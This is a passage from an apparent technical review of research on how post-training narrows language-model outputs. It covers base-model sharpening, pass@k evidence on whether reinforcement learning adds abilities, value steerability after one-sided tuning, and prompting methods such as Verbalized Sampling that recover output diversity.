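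There are too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution by repeated rewriting. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. It repeats this rewriting step ten times before extending the answer. The method uses almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a method that is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's at similar accuracy.

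The results for two 7-billion-parameter base models, compared with GRPO on mathematics, were:

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

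Sharpening recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO on MATH-500 and did better than GRPO on programming, which the GRPO training did not cover. But sampling at a low temperature alone recovered more than half of the gain on MATH-500. Sharpening recovered 61% of the remaining gap for Qwen2.5-Math and 70% for Qwen2.5.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits. With three other base models, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500, compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME problems, it was no better than greedy decoding for either of the two models they tried. For the smaller model, it also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22% and roughly doubled the number that ended in repetition. On hard problems that need long answers, the most likely responses may be wrong, or ten rewrites may be too few to find them.

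Sharpening may also work by changing a small number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) finds that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a small number of positions, which occur in clusters, where the model is uncertain about the next token.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If a base model can already produce a correct solution, reinforcement learning may only be making that solution more common. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is

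$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

A base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time and, after training, solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in several families of models, those trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RLVR version after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the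 base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that RLVR made it easier to sample but reduced the range of problems the models could solve. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning.

A model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers also read the base model's solutions to 25 difficult school mathematics problems that it had answered correctly at least once. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound, so guessing doesn't explain the result on that test. But success in one of 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Such success shows that the base model sometimes produces good solutions, which is a much weaker claim than that it has the same output distribution as the trained model.

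Yue and colleagues found that the base models led, but Zhang and colleagues found the two kinds of model nearly tied. Given 256 attempts at each AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the problems and their RL model solved 61.4%. The mixture that replaced some of the base model's tokens with the RL model's solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model is less certain. The RL model's token choices may therefore help the base model solve problems that neither model solves alone in the same number of attempts, even though the RL model alone solved no more problems than the base model.

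Other researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues this for prolonged training, *QuestA* (2025) for training on modified questions, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) for training that follows a curriculum. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. These conclusions don't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, whose claim is about the training methods of the time and who suggest longer training as a possible way past the limit. But given these conclusions, it is unsafe to assume that the base model will always limit what a model trained from it can solve.

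The disagreement also depends on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a base model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 3.2 million attempts. Training on easier problems that need only one of the steps might raise its success rate on each step to 90%, and it would then find the whole solution 59% of the time. This can be described as making existing behaviour more likely, because the base model could already do every step, or as adding a new ability, because no realistic number of its samples would have included the solution.

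Pass@*k* also needs a clear test of success, which is possible for a proof or a program but not for most conversations. RLHF rewards responses according to how much people prefer them, so results from mathematics and code do not settle whether RLHF adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to sample.

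## Prompting the tuned model to recover what training suppressed

If tuning mainly reweights responses that the base model could already produce, a prompt to the tuned model might make the suppressed ones common again. Researchers have tested prompts that ask for a viewpoint the model doesn't take by default and prompts that simply ask for more variety. Such prompts often bring back a large part of what tuning removed, but they can stop working if training pushes the model hard enough in one direction.

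### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default answers, which it gives to neutral questions, from its steerability, which is how well it can take a different position on request. A model might favour individual choice over duty to the group by default and still argue well for the group when asked. To see how one-sided training affects both, they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas. Each has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open depends on a person's attitude to uncertainty.

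The researchers trained one copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. The training questions were neutral, and the answer on the chosen side always counted as the right one. For testing, the researchers kept back all the questions about work and family and a third of the rest. They measured three things:

- *Default answers.* The share of neutral questions on which the model prefers the trained side.
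- *Steerability.* The prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- *Recognition.* The prompt describes one side and asks which of the two answers expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

A model that always picks the trained side therefore scores zero for steerability, although it obeys half of the instructions.

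The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 with SFT. The last column gives the results after further training on recognition questions alone. In the free-form rows, the model answered in its own words, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
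|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Default answers changed first. All three models chose the trained side on nearly every test question after a small fraction of their first pass through the training data. Steerability and recognition declined more slowly, often at similar rates. The results on work and family, which the training never covered, were almost the same as on the topics it did cover.

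Free-form steering declined last and by much less. When Llama was prompted for the side that training opposed, its text had an average rating of 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 after about 1,400, when training ended. By then it almost never picked that side from a list of two options, but it still wrote text that leaned that way when asked. The steerability score of 0.9% therefore overstates how completely the opposing view had disappeared.

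The formula for the RLHF optimum does not predict any of this loss. It applies to each prompt separately, so rewarding answers to neutral questions would not change the answers to steering prompts. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to others.

### Weaker penalties and longer training

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF, using learned reward models. A weaker KL penalty made its default answers more one-sided. The models chose the trained side on 52% of questions when the penalty's weight, β, was 0.2, on 69% when it was 0.05 and on 92% when it was 0.001. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of this weight.) Disagreement among annotators had a limited effect. At β = 0.001, the models still chose the trained side on 93% of questions when only 75% of the preference labels favoured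 it, and on 70% when 55% did.

In the multiple-choice tests, steerability fell during training at every penalty strength β, and it fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, the decline depended on how long the models were trained, not on how weak the penalty was. Models trained at β = 0.001 ended up easier to steer than those trained at β = 0.1, with ratings of 5.38 and 4.31 respectively.

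The RLHF measurements are less reliable than those for SFT. At β = 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their next-token probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected about 30% of their free-form answers as malformed. The training may have damaged the models more generally, which could explain some of the lost steerability.

A model can have a very strong default answer and still depart from it when asked. The DPO results for GPT-4.1 mini show this most clearly. Default answers became almost completely one-sided at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

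### Recognising the other side

A model may ignore a steering instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or it may recognize that answer and still give the trained one. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize the fitting answer. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the final Llama models from the SFT runs solely to identify which side each answer expressed. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to more than 90%. The models kept most of their default preference for one side.

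This is good evidence that one-sided training had not erased the opposing view from the weights, but weaker evidence that steering failed because recognition failed. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so it must have followed instructions on some questions where it failed the test. In a repeat with political questions from Pew surveys, SFT toward one group's majority view lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, so training on one may have directly improved responses to the other.

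The experiment deliberately differs from commercial training. Each run used between 219 and 254 questions about a single value, always with the same side as the target, and repeated them three times. Commercial training combines many goals and can include examples of following a user's instructions to take a different view. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished commercial product when the researchers began, and it was still highly steerable toward either side, so ordinary tuning had evidently not removed this ability.

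### Steering with examples

Instructions are only one way to steer a model. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) study "in-context steerability", which is how well a model uses new information in the prompt to override its usual expectations. For example, a model might see several of one person's survey answers and have to predict the next. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out an ability the model already has, such as translation. They collected more than 90 tasks and compared the released base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, at sizes from 8 to 14 billion parameters. They let the tuned models use whichever of three prompt formats worked best.

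The tuned models' accuracy was significantly lower than the base models' in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On ordinary tests of ability using the same method, the tuned models' accuracy was higher in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 2. So the tuned models could still use examples in general, but they adapted less well to an unfamiliar person or distribution.

Much of the difference comes from overconfidence. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy in predicting a person's answers fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. But the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%, because the tuned model left almost no probability for answers other than the one it predicted.

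Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether examples could restore variety. They used 22 tasks that each have many valid answers, which a program can check, and sampled 100 responses from each model at a temperature of 1. The table shows the average number of different valid responses. The last two columns cover models trained with Spectrum Tuning, a method the paper proposes.

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning from base weights | Spectrum Tuning from tuned weights |
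|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

With only a description of the task, the base models did worst because fewer than 20% of their responses were valid. Adding three examples to the prompt nearly doubled the tuned models' total but helped the base models far more. Examples therefore recovered some of the variety the tuned models had lost, but their responses were still much less varied than the base models'.

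Spectrum Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training text contains a task description followed by a randomly ordered list of many outputs from the same source, such as one person's opinions or draws from a random distribution. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. Since many outputs could come next, the best prediction gives each one a probability that matches how likely it is.

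This training worked almost as well when it started from tuned weights as when it started from base weights. On seven tests of matching a known distribution, it lowered the tuned models' average JS divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, slightly below the base models' 0.083. As with recognition training, a fairly small amount of further training undid much of the narrowing. But the models may have learned to spread their answers from the 38,800 training texts rather than recovered what the base model had, so the result doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Models trained this way are worse than ordinary tuned models on general tests, and they often ignore precise requests such as a word limit.

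### Removing the chat template

A user's message to a tuned model normally arrives inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five tuned models the same instructions for nine tasks, both in the full template and as bare text, and sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

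The bare instruction gave more varied responses in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the average embedding distance rose from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. It also rose from 0.39 to 0.56 for a version of Tülu 3 that had only been through SFT, so the effect does not require RLHF. In another test, a request for 1,024 random news headlines produced headlines overwhelmingly about science with the template and a broad mix of topics with the bare instruction.

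Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", helped only modestly. Yun and colleagues conclude that any sign of a dialogue makes the model return to the behavior it learned in tuning. The template also lowered the entropy of the first tokens, so the responses had less room to diverge later.

The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much of the narrowing comes from the template. Its main comparison also measures only variety, and some of the extra variety without a template could come from worse responses, since a tuned model may drift into continuing the text instead of answering. In a separate experiment, a mismatch between the training and testing formats hurt results on math problems and checkable instructions. Even so, the template affects any comparison that gives the tuned model its chat format and the base model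 plain text, because the measured difference then includes the effect of the format.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their evidence is that the Think models' answers generally stayed just as similar when the researchers suppressed the written reasoning. This reasonably tests whether the reasoning causes the similarity. But the test did not include prompts that asked for variety, and a model that gives similar answers to one prompt may give more varied answers to another.

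Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested a prompt meant to recover responses that training suppressed. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user also tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution, or only from responses with a probability below a limit such as 0.10. A program can then keep all five responses or choose one at random according to the stated probabilities. This avoids a weakness of tuned models, which can often describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

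The researchers compared this method with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. They tested open models and closed ones such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as single requests, measured by embedding distance. The larger GPT-4.1 and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones.

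Human judges also rated how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement in jokes, but for poems and stories, the request for probabilities adds more than the list does.

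One experiment compared poems from the Llama 3.1 70B base model, which had a variety score of 45.4%, with poems from its tuned version, Tülu 3. Single requests to Tülu 3 scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for single requests, closing about 56% of the gap between single requests and the base model. This contradicts the general claim by Karouzos and colleagues, at least for poems and this measure of variety, but not their narrower finding that answering without written reasoning does not restore variety.

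Recovering variety is easier than recovering the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues sampled 30 responses in six batches of five. If every batch contained the same five poems, 83% of the pairs of responses would still differ, so the average distance between responses would be high even though a user would see only five poems. A separate test on 40 questions such as "Name a US state" is less affected by this problem because it counts how many of the possible answers appear. Verbalized Sampling covered more answers than the alternatives on this test too, and nearly all of them were correct.

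In the same test, the answer frequencies were closer to those in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities for the US states, their KL divergence from the RedPajama frequencies was only 0.12. This suggests that a tuned model can still report roughly how common different answers are. But RedPajama is only a stand-in for the model's own training data, and state names are a much simpler case than poems.

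In simulated conversations about giving to charity, Verbalized Sampling also brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real participants, although the language remained more complex than theirs. Zhang and colleagues then had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three tests was 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. The basic version of the prompt somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, mainly in smaller models, but versions with step-by-step reasoning or several turns could improve it in larger ones.

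### The explanation from typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to typicality bias, their name for annotators' preference for responses that are already likely under the base model. They argue that training makes a model give the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. If the prompt requests one joke, that response is a well-known joke, but if it requests a distribution of jokes, the response contains several.

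A test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Annotators tended to rate the response that was more likely under a base model as more helpful. The estimated weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

The preference is real, but it may not all be bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate also can't be used to predict how far training narrows a model, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is only 0.0057 per unit of the total. At β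 = 0.1, the optimum would raise the base model's probabilities to the power 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7.

The prompt's success is not strong evidence for the explanation either. A prompt that requests low-probability responses is asking for unusual ones, and a model could produce those whatever had caused the narrowing. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt did make Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses more varied, but this is consistent with both the explanation and the model simply following the instruction.

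### Later tests of prompts for variety

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking a model for as many valid answers as possible in a single prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. They scored sets of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones.

Even with a list prompt, the best of 18 tuned models reached only 23.8% of the maximum score on requests taken from real conversations. The maximum would require 50 distinct answers of the highest quality. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33.0%, so other tuned models can supply some of the variety that one model lacks, without going back to a base model.

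Prompts for variety work better in some settings than in others. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply combining them with retrieval, where a model answers from documents found by a search. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of randomness. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 18 different shades by default and 16 with this method. After reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers for differing from each other, it gave 40. This is only one question, but it shows that a prompt designed to increase variety can fail even when the model could give many more valid answers.
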